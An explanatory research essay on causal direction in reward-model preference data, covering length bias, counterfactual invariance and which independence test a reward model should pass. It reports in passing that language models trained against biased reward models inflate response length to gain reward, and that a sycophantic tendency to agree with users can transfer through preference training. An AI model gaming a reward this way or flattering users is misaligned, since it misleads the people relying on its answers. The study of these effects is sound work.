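# Does the text cause the preference label or the label cause the text? Causal direction in preference data and the independence conditions that follow

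## Preference labels, reward models and causal graphs

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. Chatbot developers fit reward models to preference data, which consists of pairs of responses with one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They then use the scores to adjust the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

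Preference data can be produced in two orders. Often the two responses exist first and a judge compares them. Sometimes the verdict comes first, and a person or a language model writes one response to be good and another to be bad. The finished files look the same, but Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) proved in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that, for text classifiers, the order largely determines which statistical pattern a score shows when an irrelevant feature, such as text length, does not affect it.

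### From comparisons to scores

One preference example holds a prompt, two responses and a label. Let X₁ and X₂ be the two texts, each consisting of the prompt and one of the responses, and let the label L be 1 if X₁ won the comparison and 0 if X₂ did. For a single response, L is the mark it carries, chosen or rejected. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains. Many judges grade the strength of their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, but training usually keeps only the winner. The label records only which response was judged better, so a chosen response may still be wrong.

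The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired contests, turns these comparisons into scores. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item 1 beats item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). If r is the score and p = eʳ, this becomes

P(X₁ beats X₂) = σ(r(X₁) − r(X₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training searches for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. With X⁺ for the chosen text and X⁻ for the rejected one, each pair contributes the loss

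−log σ(r(X⁺) − r(X⁻)).

The loss is 0.69 when the chosen and rejected texts have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen text leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2 points. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the absolute level of a score means nothing by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any function of the prompt to every score fits the data exactly as well. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another.

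Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, they sample several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Both methods make whatever raises the score more common in the output, whether or not the judges cared about it.

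### A reward that grows with length

A reward model can lower its Bradley–Terry loss by rewarding any property of the text that correlates with winning, whatever the reason for the verdict. Response length is the best-documented case. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how often the longer response was the chosen one in three preference datasets. It was chosen 55.7% of the time in WebGPT (human verdicts on answers to open questions), 59.6% in a set of Stack Exchange answers with upvotes as the verdict, and 63.1% in RLCD, where a language model was instructed to write the better and worse responses. These tilts toward length are mild, but the reward models trained on the datasets had much stronger ones. Among eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

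The amplification has a fairly simple explanation. Most pairs were hard, and the reward models gave the two responses similar scores. When the scores were far apart, the preferred response was usually the longer one, and the confident mistakes were overwhelmingly on pairs where the shorter one was preferred. Reinforcement learning then increased the average output on WebGPT from 100 to 230 tokens (word pieces). When Singhal and colleagues compared outputs of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. On the Stack Exchange data about half remained, so length explained only part of the gain there.

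Those experiments used small models from 2023, and results from newer models are less uniform. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent, on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a concise correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). Length had a statistically significant effect on all five models, but not in the same direction. The oldest model did no better than chance at ranking the concise correct answer above the incorrect one, but it ranked the verbose correct answer above the incorrect one at a high rate. Several of the newer models scored verbose correct answers below short incorrect ones. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity and seem to have overcorrected.

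Crude corrections can also make reward models less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that scores still correlate with length. It cites work by Bu and colleagues in which balancing the data by length weakened this correlation but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer answer.

Let Z be length, the irrelevant attribute. That length is irrelevant is the analyst's assumption, and it is contestable, since a longer answer may simply contain more information. The analyst also has to choose a unit for Z. Singhal and colleagues count tokens, while *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters.

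### Causal graphs and their paths

Correlation alone cannot settle whether a reward model responds to length itself or to something that accompanies length, because the question is causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of storks. The number of storks in a region helps predict its birth rate, but importing storks would not raise it. Importing storks is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and leaving the rest of the system to run as before.

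A causal graph represents the effects of interventions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from A to B means that A directly influences B. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a mechanism that computes its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and its own random noise. The graphs are useful for data analysis because of the causal Markov assumption, under which a variable is independent, given its parents, of everything that is not downstream of it. Three small graphs show what this assumption implies for length Z and label L.

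In a chain, Z → M → L, length (Z) affects the label (L) through a third variable, M. Let M be the amount of explanation in a response. Longer responses have room for more explanation, and judges like explanation, so length and label are associated. Because M is the only parent of L, holding M fixed blocks the path, and length carries no further information about the label among responses with the same amount of explanation.

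In a common-cause structure, Z ← U → L, neither Z nor L affects the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics that draw long, technical responses and who also prefer detail because of their profession. Here U is expertise. Across all users, people prefer long responses more often, but the association disappears among experts alone or laypeople alone. When nobody has recorded U, as is common, this is called confounding.

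In a collider, Z → S ← L, the rule reverses. Neither Z nor L has a parent, so they are independent until one fixes S, which makes them dependent. Suppose a file holds 400 responses, 100 each of long chosen, long rejected, short chosen and short rejected, so that length and label are unrelated. A curator decides that the short chosen responses teach little and deletes them. Of the 300 responses left, half of the long ones are chosen and none of the short ones are. Length now predicts the label, although it did not influence any label. Here S is whether a response stays in the file, and anyone who trains on the file fixes S without meaning to, which is called selection. Veitch and colleagues give an example with films. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating will be correlated in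 the data.

The text, like a filter, can be a collider. This happens whenever both an intended verdict and a length target influence it. Suppose a writer receives two unrelated instructions, one on whether the answer should be good or bad and one on its length, and the answer leaves out a crucial step. Either instruction could explain the omission. If we then learn that the word limit was generous, it becomes more likely that the writer was told to make the answer bad. The two instructions are independent, but they become dependent once we condition on the text.

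The same rules apply at each intermediate point on a longer path. Fixing a variable downstream of a collider also opens the path at that collider. A path transmits dependence only if every point on it does, and two variables are independent if every path between them is blocked at one or more points. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who did much to develop the theory, called this test d-separation. An open path implies dependence only if we also assume that separate influences do not cancel exactly.

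### Causal and anticausal learning

Schölkopf and colleagues used these graphs to draw a distinction that machine learning researchers had mostly overlooked. A program that predicts an output from an input may be predicting an effect from its cause, or a cause from its effect. They called the second task anticausal and gave handwriting recognition as an example. When a person writes a 7, the intention to write that digit moves the hand, which produces the image. The program has to infer the intention from the image, against the direction of the causal arrows.

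The argument that causal direction matters assumes that the process turning a cause into an effect contains no information about how often each cause occurs. If the text X causes the label L, more unlabelled texts improve the estimate of which texts occur but do not help in learning how labels depend on them. If L causes X, the distribution of texts already reflects the labels, so the extra texts may help. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, surveyed more than 100 published results on language tasks and found them consistent with this prediction.

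Jin and colleagues also offer a practical rule for data that people produce. Whatever exists first is typically the cause, provided that someone made the later thing in response to it. The same task can therefore be causal or anticausal. Inferring intent from text is anticausal learning if writers stated their intent before writing, and causal learning if other people read the text afterwards and annotated the intent.

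The same rule applies to preference data. The data are causal (X → L) when a judge responds to finished text, because a different text might have received a different verdict. They are anticausal (L → X) when the intended verdict shaped the writing. An instruction to "write a poor answer" instead of "write a good one" would have produced a different text, but editing the text afterwards would not change the instruction. The reward model maps text to a score in both cases.

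An analyst generally cannot tell from the texts and labels alone whether the text caused the label or the label caused the text. As Schölkopf and colleagues note, two variables on their own offer no conditional independence to test, so the analyst has to infer the direction from stronger assumptions about the mechanism or from knowing how the data were collected.

### What it means for a score to ignore length

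Veitch and colleagues define the goal by way of texts that nobody wrote. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed had the irrelevant attribute been z, with all else left as it was. A score r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(X(z)) = r(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

apart from exceptions of probability zero. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, carried the definition over to reward models, with length as one of their cases. It is a demand on every individual text. A score that rose for half of all responses when they grew longer, and fell equally for the other half, would show no effect of length on average and would still fail. Put differently, an invariant score may depend only on the part of X that Z does not influence, the invariant part of the text. That is strict. If extra length brings extra explanation, an invariant reward gives no credit for the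 explanation either, which is one reason to think carefully before declaring an attribute irrelevant.

Checking the condition would require both X(z) and X(z′), but a dataset contains only one of them. If a response has 100 words, Wang and colleagues remark that it is very hard to produce the same response in 50. Cutting it in half may remove the answer, and asking a language model to shorten it may change the tone or drop a caveat. The verbose answers of Fein and colleagues approximate the same response at a different length. Such approximations are good enough for a test on school mathematics, where one can verify that the answer is still correct, but much less reliable for advice or essays. This difficulty is general in causal inference. For example, we can observe what happens to a patient with a drug or without it, but not both.

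Comparing different responses does not solve this problem. Suppose every correct response in a dataset has 200 words and every incorrect one has 100. Reward A gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 otherwise, while reward B gives 1 point for any response over 150 words and 0 otherwise. The two agree on every text in the dataset, so no statistic computed from it can distinguish them, yet A is invariant (as long as length does not itself make answers correct) and B depends only on length. Real data are less extreme, and a few short correct responses would distinguish B from A. But length also correlates with detail, formatting and effort, and data that remove its correlation with one of these may leave it correlated with another.

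Ordinary data provide a score, a length and a label for each response. If a reward is invariant, its scores could be unrelated to length across all responses, or only among responses with the same label. The path rules decide which, because they determine how length can become associated with the invariant part of the text. The answer depends on causal direction because the label comes after the text in the graph when a judge reacts to a text, but before it when a writer aims at a verdict.

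## Which comes first in real preference datasets

Jin and colleagues' rule has an exception that matters for preference data, which is that if a third thing produced both items, neither caused the other, even if one existed first. The order can also differ between datasets for the same task, as it does for intent labels and question answering. For SQuAD, a dataset of reading questions, annotators received a passage and wrote questions to fit it. Natural Questions started from real search queries, and the answers came later. A program that predicts answers therefore predicts a cause on SQuAD and an effect on Natural Questions. Jin and colleagues note that researchers often combine such datasets without considering causal direction.

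For preference data, the question is whether the label could have changed if someone had replaced one of the responses just before the labelling.

### Judges who read finished text

In HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, the text clearly came before the label. People compared two finished chatbot responses, picking the more helpful one in one part of the dataset and the more harmful one in the other. In the second part, the dataset labels as "chosen" the response they did not pick.

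In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), developers replace the human judge with a language model, as they often do. In the usual version, as *RLCD* (Yang, Klein et al., 2023) describes it, a model writes two independent responses to the same prompt, and a second model, often a copy of the first, scores them. GPT-4 was the judge for UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many language models. For Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, the developers collected strong models' responses to 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score them. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) reports that they formed pairs by "selecting the highest-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected", and puts the cost of the scoring at about $10,000.

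In all of these cases the text causes the label, whether the judge is good or bad. Weak judges are common, though. Yang and colleagues show a pair judged by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model in which both responses helped the user do something unethical. The model preferred one by 58% to 42%, and that margin was at the 60th percentile, so most of its verdicts were even closer to 50-50. Two responses to the same prompt from the same model are often about equally good, so a weak judge has little basis for choosing between them. This is the main reason for choosing the labels before generating the text.

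### Labels that precede the text

RLCD, the method of Yang and colleagues, has the same model answer two versions of each prompt, a positive one containing a short description such as "harmless response" and a negative one containing its opposite. Yang and colleagues then "automatically label" the answer to the positive prompt as preferred, "without further post hoc scoring", even when it is the worse of the two.

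The RLCD prompts had to meet two criteria. The positive prompt should be more likely to bring out the desired attribute, and the two prompts should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible, to keep the intended label from influencing the irrelevant attribute Z. This did not fully work for length, since Singhal and colleagues found that the chosen responses in RLCD tend to be longer. Prompting for a helpful answer probably also produces a longer one, however closely the wording is matched.

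Other methods label responses according to which model wrote them. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for their system ALMoST on the rule of thumb that a "Larger LLM with More and Better shots might give better response overall." (Shots are example conversations placed in the prompt.) Five configurations answered every query, from a 30-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples down to a 7-billion-parameter model with one example, and the answers were ranked by configuration. Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but replaced the GPT-4o judge with model size "as a proxy for quality". They took all chosen responses from a 3-billion-parameter model and all rejected ones from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. They acknowledge that the smaller model sometimes writes the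 better answer, but the model trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3 on a set of eleven benchmarks.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, which takes prompts from an existing training set and marks the response in that set as chosen and the response of the model in training as rejected. After each round, the improved model writes new rejected responses. Chen and colleagues describe the chosen responses as human text, but in their experiments these came from UltraChat, a corpus of dialogues generated by OpenAI's models, so the labels separate one model's text from another's.

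SPIN also shows that a training method can depend on features an analyst considers irrelevant. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training settles only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the reference responses, including their length and tone. SPIN's objective therefore conflicts with the goal of a reward that ignores length.

Developers can also edit an existing response to make it better or worse, as in Crome, a method for augmenting reward-model training data. The causal direction may then differ between the two texts in a pair, because the original was written before anyone chose a label, while the edited version was written to be better or worse.

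When the label depends on which writer produced the response, every systematic difference between the two writers goes along with the label, including unintended ones. Training can respond strongly to such differences. In a small experiment, Geng and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response before training and 81.1 after training on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two. It averaged 1.1 when the labels were reversed and 6.1 when both responses had the same number of headings. The difference in headings was deliberate and easy to count, but two models of different sizes differ in many ways, some of them unwelcome. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*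 (2026) examines pairs in which a large Qwen3 model wrote the chosen response and a small one wrote the rejected response, and reports that a tendency to agree with the user can pass to the trained model even though the data are neutral.

Relying on a single pair of models may also reduce quality. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), three single-pair datasets raised the average benchmark score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by 0.2 to 1.3 points, while a preference mixture raised it by 3.2 points.

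| Method or dataset | Why a response is "chosen" | What comes first |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | A person found it more helpful, or less harmful, than another finished response | Text |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 rated it higher | Text |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o gave it the highest score | Text |
| RLCD | It answers the prompt that asks for good behavior | Intended quality |
| ALMoST | A larger or better-prompted model wrote it | Intended quality, followed by filters that read the text |
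| Delta learning (Geng and colleagues) | The larger of two models wrote it | Identity of the writer |
| SPIN | It comes from the reference dataset | Identity of the writer |
| Edited pairs, as in Crome | An editor improved it, or made its rival worse | Intended quality, for the edited text |

### When the writer determines both text and label

The label in the lower half of the table does not literally cause the text. In Geng and colleagues' data, the choice of model determines both the text and the label, which is the common-cause structure that Jin and colleagues' proviso excludes. But when there are only two models and the larger one's text is always chosen, "chosen" and "written by the larger model" are the same variable, so one can draw the arrow from L to X.

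With more than two writers, the preference label no longer identifies the writer. Suppose three ALMoST configurations produce the responses A, B and C, in descending order of expected quality. The rule yields the pairs A over B, A over C, and B over C. Response B is rejected in one pair and chosen in another, although its text is identical in both. The label therefore cannot have caused the text of B, and the configuration came first. An anticausal analysis of such data should ideally keep a record of the configuration, since "chosen" responses come from several configurations.

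Wrong labels also have different causes in the two kinds of data. A judge can mislabel a pair by misjudging the text. When labels are based on model size, they are wrong whenever the smaller model writes the better answer. Such a label still records correctly which model wrote each answer, and the error is in assuming that the larger model's answer is always better. A more careful judge would prevent the first kind of error, but correcting the second requires replacing the labels.

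### Datasets that combine both orders

Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD responses but replaced the automatic labels by having a language model score each pair, which makes the label an effect of the text. They trained a chatbot on each version of the data and had GPT-4 compare the two. When LLaMA-7B generated the pairs and the new labels, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task. With the 30-billion-parameter model, the results were close on harmlessness and helpfulness, but GPT-4 preferred the chatbot trained on the new labels in 64% of comparisons on story outlines. Yang and colleagues conclude that the small model was better at writing contrasting responses than at judging them, and that the larger model was a competent judge.

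The comparison is weak evidence about causal direction itself, because the accuracy of the labels changed along with their origin. It does show that the direction depends on where the label came from, not on the text. Rescoring also leaves the text unchanged, so if the positive prompt produced longer responses, length can still correlate with the new label when the judge tends to agree with the old label.

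ALMoST mixes the two orders less obviously. Kim and colleagues found that their rule of thumb was often wrong and that the resulting noise made training unstable, so they applied two filters. One discarded bad responses, such as those containing "I don't know", and then kept a pair if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, or longer than M − S/2, where M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of all responses to that query. If M is 800 characters and S is 400, the threshold is 600. The filter then keeps a pair whose chosen response has 700 characters and whose rejected response has 900, but drops a pair where the lengths are 500 and 700.

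Kim and colleagues designed this rule to avoid a length bias, and it is milder than keeping only pairs with a longer chosen response. But it can remove only pairs in which the chosen response is no longer than the rejected one, so it can only increase the share of pairs in which the longer response wins. The rule therefore selects on length and label together, like the curator who deletes short chosen responses.

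The other filter was a reward model that Kim and colleagues had trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They kept a pair only if this model ranked it the same way as the rule of thumb. Each surviving label thus depends on both the configuration that generated the text and the reward model's scores for the finished text. The filter probably introduced some of the reward model's own preferences, which may have included a preference for length. Singhal and colleagues found that preference in a different reward model trained on Stack Exchange answers.

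The most common mixture is probably a simple pool of both kinds of pair. For the instruction-following version of *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) combined pairs labeled by which model wrote each response with pairs judged by a GPT model. The chosen responses tended to be longer in both parts, and the researchers adjusted the lengths to encourage concise answers. In the first part, the larger model may simply write more, whereas in the second, the judge may like longer answers or something that takes more words to say.

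Jin and colleagues' advice on translation data applies directly to a pool like this. They recommend collecting data in one direction only or marking the direction of every example, so that later users can treat the two directions differently. Marking the whole dataset as "mixed" would not allow that.

### The case for treating labels as outcomes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the text as coming before the label in all preference data. In their framework, borrowed from the analysis of medical trials, the prompt and the two responses are a treatment assigned to a labeller, and the label is the outcome. Each labeller has a set of potential outcomes, which are the verdicts they would give on every possible pair of responses. The dataset records only the verdict on the pair the labeller actually saw.

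We can estimate the average potential outcomes from the recorded verdicts under three assumptions. Consistency means the recorded label is the verdict the labeller would give on that pair. Unconfoundedness means the pairs people see are unrelated to the verdicts they are disposed to give. Positivity means every combination of texts has some chance of appearing. If all three hold, we can calculate the difference between two rewards from the win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that beats another in 73% of comparisons has a reward about 1 higher.

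The strongest argument for this view is that it matches what developers want from a reward model, which is to know how a person's verdict would change if the response were more concise or more accurate. That is a question about the effect of text on labels. The framework also shows that collecting the text before the labels is not enough to isolate this effect. In HH-RLHF, the people who judged harmlessness also wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, so their objective influenced both the prompt and the verdict.

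To measure how much this lowers accuracy, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels, so that every pair was labeled for both objectives. When the type of prompt always matched the objective in training, all three of their reward models performed well on matching test pairs but fell to just under 55% accuracy on pairs that combined a helpfulness objective with a harmlessness prompt, or the reverse. Guessing would give 50%. Weakening the link between prompt and objective in the training data raised accuracy on those pairs.

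Positivity is also hard to satisfy for text, since almost every possible response is absent from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require only that every combination of relevant features can occur. In a test on UltraFeedback, they let the reward depend on truthfulness and instruction following and varied the correlation between the two in the training data. Accuracy on test pairs where the features were negatively correlated was 64.5% with no training correlation and 57.8% with a training correlation of 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

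In label-first data such as RLCD's, the text has no effect on the label, because swapping a response for a different text would leave the label unchanged. A reward model trained on these pairs will still assign very different rewards to different texts. Unconfoundedness fails because the prompt that produced the text also determined the label.

One can work out what those differences measure. For a given user query, let p₊(x) be the probability that the positive prompt produces the text x, and p₋(x) the probability that the negative prompt does. Suppose the model writes the two responses independently and the dataset shows them in random order. Either X₁ came from the positive prompt and X₂ from the negative one, or the other way round. By Bayes' rule, the probability that X₁ is the chosen response is

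p₊(X₁) p₋(X₂) / [p₊(X₁) p₋(X₂) + p₋(X₁) p₊(X₂)] = σ(r(X₁) − r(X₂)), with r(x) = log [p₊(x) / p₋(x)].

This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, although nobody compared the texts. A text that the positive prompt produces three times as often as the negative prompt has a reward of log 3, or about 1.1. The reward measures how strongly a text indicates which prompt produced it. If the positive prompt tends to produce longer answers, length is legitimate evidence of the prompt, and a well-trained reward model will use it. The same formula applies when the texts come from two models of different sizes. The score in SPIN also has this form, as a multiple of the log ratio of a text's probabilities under the new and old models.

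### The case for a hidden quality behind the text

One might object that judged text also reflects something that came before it. A knowledgeable and careful author writes a good answer, and the judge tries to infer that quality from the text. Jin and colleagues classify the prediction of sentiment from reviews as anticausal for a similar reason: the reviewer's feeling about the product came first and produced the review. But the direction is not obvious even for sentiment. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) devotes a separate chapter to it as a case in which the causal relations are not evident beforehand.

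Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, develop the idea of a hidden cause in detail and describe part of their method as "anti-causal engineering". In their causal graph, an intention in the prompt, such as what the user wants to know, and an unrelated artifact, such as verbosity or flattery, together produce the response. The artifact plays the role of Z. They assume that the representation of a response is the sum of one part from the intention and another from the artifact.

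The goal is to recover the intention from the response. The method uses four responses to each of 20,000 prompts to train a simple linear decoder, which predicts a numerical representation of the prompt from each response. What the four responses have in common should mostly reflect the prompt, while their stylistic differences should average out. The prediction error serves as a score, and a low error means that the response fits the prompt well. As in handwriting recognition, "anti-causal" here means reasoning from an effect back to its cause, but the effect is the response and the cause is the intention, not the preference label.

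One of Lu and colleagues' own results supports this reading. They had a language model rewrite chosen responses in a different style while preserving the facts, and the decoder's error was lower for the original in 87.7% of cases. But its accuracy in separating chosen from rejected responses was close to 50%, so the hidden quantity it recovers is not the quality on which judges based their verdicts. They regard this as an advantage because the score adds information that the labels lack.

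A hidden cause of the text reverses the causal direction only if it also affects the label by some route other than the text. If the author's skill influences the text and the judge sees only the text, the graph is a chain from skill to text to label, and the text still causes the label. If the judge knows which company's model wrote the response and favors that company, there is a second path from the author to the label. In RLCD and SPIN, the origin of the text alone determines the label. The argument from hidden quality is therefore persuasive for data of that kind, but for ordinary judged pairs it only adds a variable upstream of the text.

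### What can settle the direction

The best evidence of causal direction is a record that shows which model and prompt produced each response, who or what assigned the label, whether the judge knew the source, and which pairs were removed afterwards. If the judge is an AI model that is still available, an analyst can also change a response and have the model judge it again. This test isn't possible for a dataset like RLCD, which has no judge.

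If the record is missing, one can look for traces of the direction in the data. Jin and colleagues proposed a test based on description length, the number of bits needed to encode a dataset. If causes and the mechanism that turns them into effects share no information, then encoding the causes first and the effects second should take fewer bits than the reverse. The ideal measure, the length of the shortest program that reproduces the data, cannot be computed in general, so Jin and colleagues approximated it by training models on a growing portion of the data and counting the bits needed to encode the next portion. They used a language model to encode one side alone and a translation model to encode the other side given the first.

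Jin and colleagues tested this on translations because the original text is known to cause the translation. They built six datasets from European Parliament speeches and news articles, one for each direction between English, Spanish and French. For Spanish translations of English originals, encoding the English first took 2.080 million bits and encoding the Spanish first took 2.427 million. Encoding the original first took fewer bits in five of the six datasets. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since random guessing would be right at least five times out of six with a probability of 11%. They know of no established way to test whether such differences are statistically significant.

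The test failed in one case, English translations of French originals, where encoding the French first took 759 thousand bits and encoding the English first took 703 thousand. English first was also shorter when the English text was the original. The test picked English as the cause both times, which suggests that its result depended on a difference between the languages or the models and not on the direction of translation. Jin and colleagues point to the small size of the dataset and to confounding through shared grammar and meaning.

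Preference data would be a much harder case. Jin and colleagues chose translation because both sides are sentences, whereas in classification one side is a long text and the other is one of a few labels. A preference label carries at most one bit per pair, while the two responses may take hundreds or thousands of bits to encode. In theory, knowing either the label or the text can shorten the description of the other by at most one bit. A slightly better or worse language model would change the total description length by far more.

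Jin and colleagues also suggest measuring how much a model benefits from unlabelled text, which should help mainly in the anticausal direction. In their survey, it helped by an average of 1.70 points across 50 anticausal results and 0.04 points across 55 causal ones. But the standard deviations were 2.05 and 4.23 points, so a one-point gain on a single dataset would not be unusual in either group. None of the surveyed tasks involved preference pairs, and they warn that the choice of published studies may have exaggerated the difference.

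## From the causal graph to an independence condition

An analyst who knows how a preference dataset was produced can draw its causal graph, and the graph implies a statistical test that every invariant reward must pass. Theorem 3.2 of Veitch and colleagues derives this test from the graph for one text with one label. We can apply it to preference data by treating each response separately, with L = 1 for a chosen response and L = 0 for a rejected one, and ignoring for now that responses come in pairs. The proof isolates the part of the text that an invariant score may use, then checks whether any path in the graph connects that part to Z.

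### Three parts of a text

A response has too many properties that might matter, such as its topic, accuracy, tone and layout, to give each its own node in a causal graph. Veitch and colleagues divide the text only by its causal relations to Z and L. The invariant part, V, is whatever Z does not influence. N is the part that has no causal connection to L, though Z may influence it. B is the remainder, which has causal connections to both Z and L.

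If Z is length and the judge reads finished answers, V might include whether the answer's central claim is true. N might include stock phrases that a writer adds to reach a word count and that the judge skims over. B might include the amount of explanation, which tends to grow with length and to please the judge. In Veitch and colleagues' example, Z is the sentiment of a product review on a shopping site, and L records whether readers voted the review helpful. An enthusiastic reviewer tends to write in more detail, which makes readers more likely to vote the review helpful, so the detail belongs to B. The analyst doesn't have to identify these parts in an actual text, because the proof uses only the arrows into and out of them.

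An invariant score can depend only on V. Suppose that Z has two values, short and long. Every response then has two versions, X(short) and X(long), and the writer produced one of them. An invariant score is the same for both versions, so it can be computed from the two versions without knowing which one the writer produced. It can also be computed from the written text alone, because the reward model reads nothing else. Veitch and colleagues define V as the information that can be obtained both from the written text and from the two versions without knowing which one the writer produced. Conversely, any function of V is invariant, because a change of length only changes which version the writer produces. Veitch and colleagues prove that such a V exists whenever Z is discrete, as a token count is.

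V may contain very little. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that when all variables are discrete, an invariant score can in almost every causal model use only variables that Z does not influence at all. The exceptions require effects that match exactly. If Z influences every variable in the text, the only invariant scores are constants, which cannot rank texts. This is a concern when Z is length, since a writer given twice the space may well choose different arguments and examples. It is a reason to define Z narrowly, for instance as padding instead of word count, if the analyst can measure padding.

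### Tracing the paths

Since r depends only on V, r is independent of Z whenever V is, and the same holds within each label. We now need to find the paths between V and Z.

When the text comes first, V and B both influence the label, and Z influences B and N. Length and label may also be connected outside the text, either by an unobserved common cause U (confounding) or by a filter S that depends on both (selection). Suppose first that there is no filter. The only arrow at V runs to L, so every path from V to Z starts there. One continues through the text, V → L ← B ← Z, and the other through the common cause, V → L ← U → Z. L is a collider on both, so it blocks them as long as nobody conditions on it. V is therefore independent of Z, and an invariant reward satisfies

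r ⟂ Z.

The strength of the association between length and label does not matter. But holding the label fixed opens both paths, so an invariant reward will usually fail the label-conditional test on such data.

A filter adds the path V → L → S ← Z. S is a collider, but training on the filtered file conditions on it, so the path is open. The marginal condition then fails even for an invariant reward. Holding L fixed closes this path, because L is an ordinary intermediate point on it. But it also opens the paths through B and U, so Veitch and colleagues need two further assumptions, namely that there is no confounding and that the association between length and label is purely spurious. Under these assumptions an invariant reward satisfies

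r ⟂ Z | L.

An association is purely spurious when L ⟂ X | V, Z. Taken literally, this condition is slightly too weak for the proof. If a judge reacts to the word count itself, V and Z cover everything the judge responds to, so the condition holds. But length still influences the verdict through the text, and conditioning on L opens that path. Veitch and colleagues explain the assumption as meaning that V would suffice to estimate the label if the non-causal association did not exist. The proof needs this stronger reading, under which length has no effect of its own on the verdict.

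Suppose a dataset has 400 responses, 100 for each combination of good or bad content and long or short text. The judge ignores length and chooses 80% of the good responses and 20% of the bad ones. A curator then randomly deletes three-quarters of the short chosen responses. Of the 125 remaining short responses, 40 (32%) are good, compared with half of the 200 long ones. This selection makes a reward that tracks only content quality look biased toward length. The reward does not look biased within each label, because at either length 80% of chosen responses and 20% of rejected ones are good.

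When the label comes first, it influences V and B, while Z influences B and N. The only arrow at V now comes from L, so every path from V to Z begins V ← L, and L is never a collider on it. Conditioning on L blocks all these paths, including those through a common cause, a filter or the text. The same holds if L influences Z directly, as when a prompt for a good answer also produces a longer one. An invariant reward therefore satisfies r ⟂ Z | L without assumptions about confounding, selection or spuriousness. If length and label are associated, the reward will generally fail the marginal test.

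| What came first | Why length and label go together | Condition that an invariant reward meets |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Any reason | Label-conditional independence |
| Text | Length influences the verdict, or confounding, or both | Marginal independence |
| Text | Selection only, and length does not influence the verdict | Label-conditional independence |
| Text | Selection, combined with confounding or with an influence of length on the verdict | Neither, in general |

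The causal direction alone does not determine the independence condition, because text-first data fall into three different rows. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion for image classifiers. It assumes that hidden features of the input cause the label and varies only why an irrelevant attribute is associated with the label. A common cause implies the marginal condition, while selection or an influence of the label on the attribute implies the label-conditional one. The paper proves that no single condition is valid for all of these graphs, so any method that always enforces the same one must fail on some dataset.

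One of their experiments also shows that conditions other than these two may be worth considering. They used photographs of toys whose category influenced the lighting, and measured accuracy on images from a source absent from training. Accuracy was 72.7% when they enforced the marginal condition, 79.7% with the label-conditional one, which their theory favors, and 85.4% with independence within each combination of label and image source. The sources contained different toys, so the source was connected to both the relevant features and the lighting.

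Fawkes and Evans give a general rule that covers such cases. Adjusting for a valid adjustment set makes the observed association between Z and the score equal to the causal effect of Z on the score. That effect is zero for an invariant score, so the score must be independent of Z given the variables in the set. The results of Veitch and colleagues are special cases. The rule also excludes any variable downstream of something through which Z affects the score, so the label is not a valid choice when length influences the verdict by way of the text.

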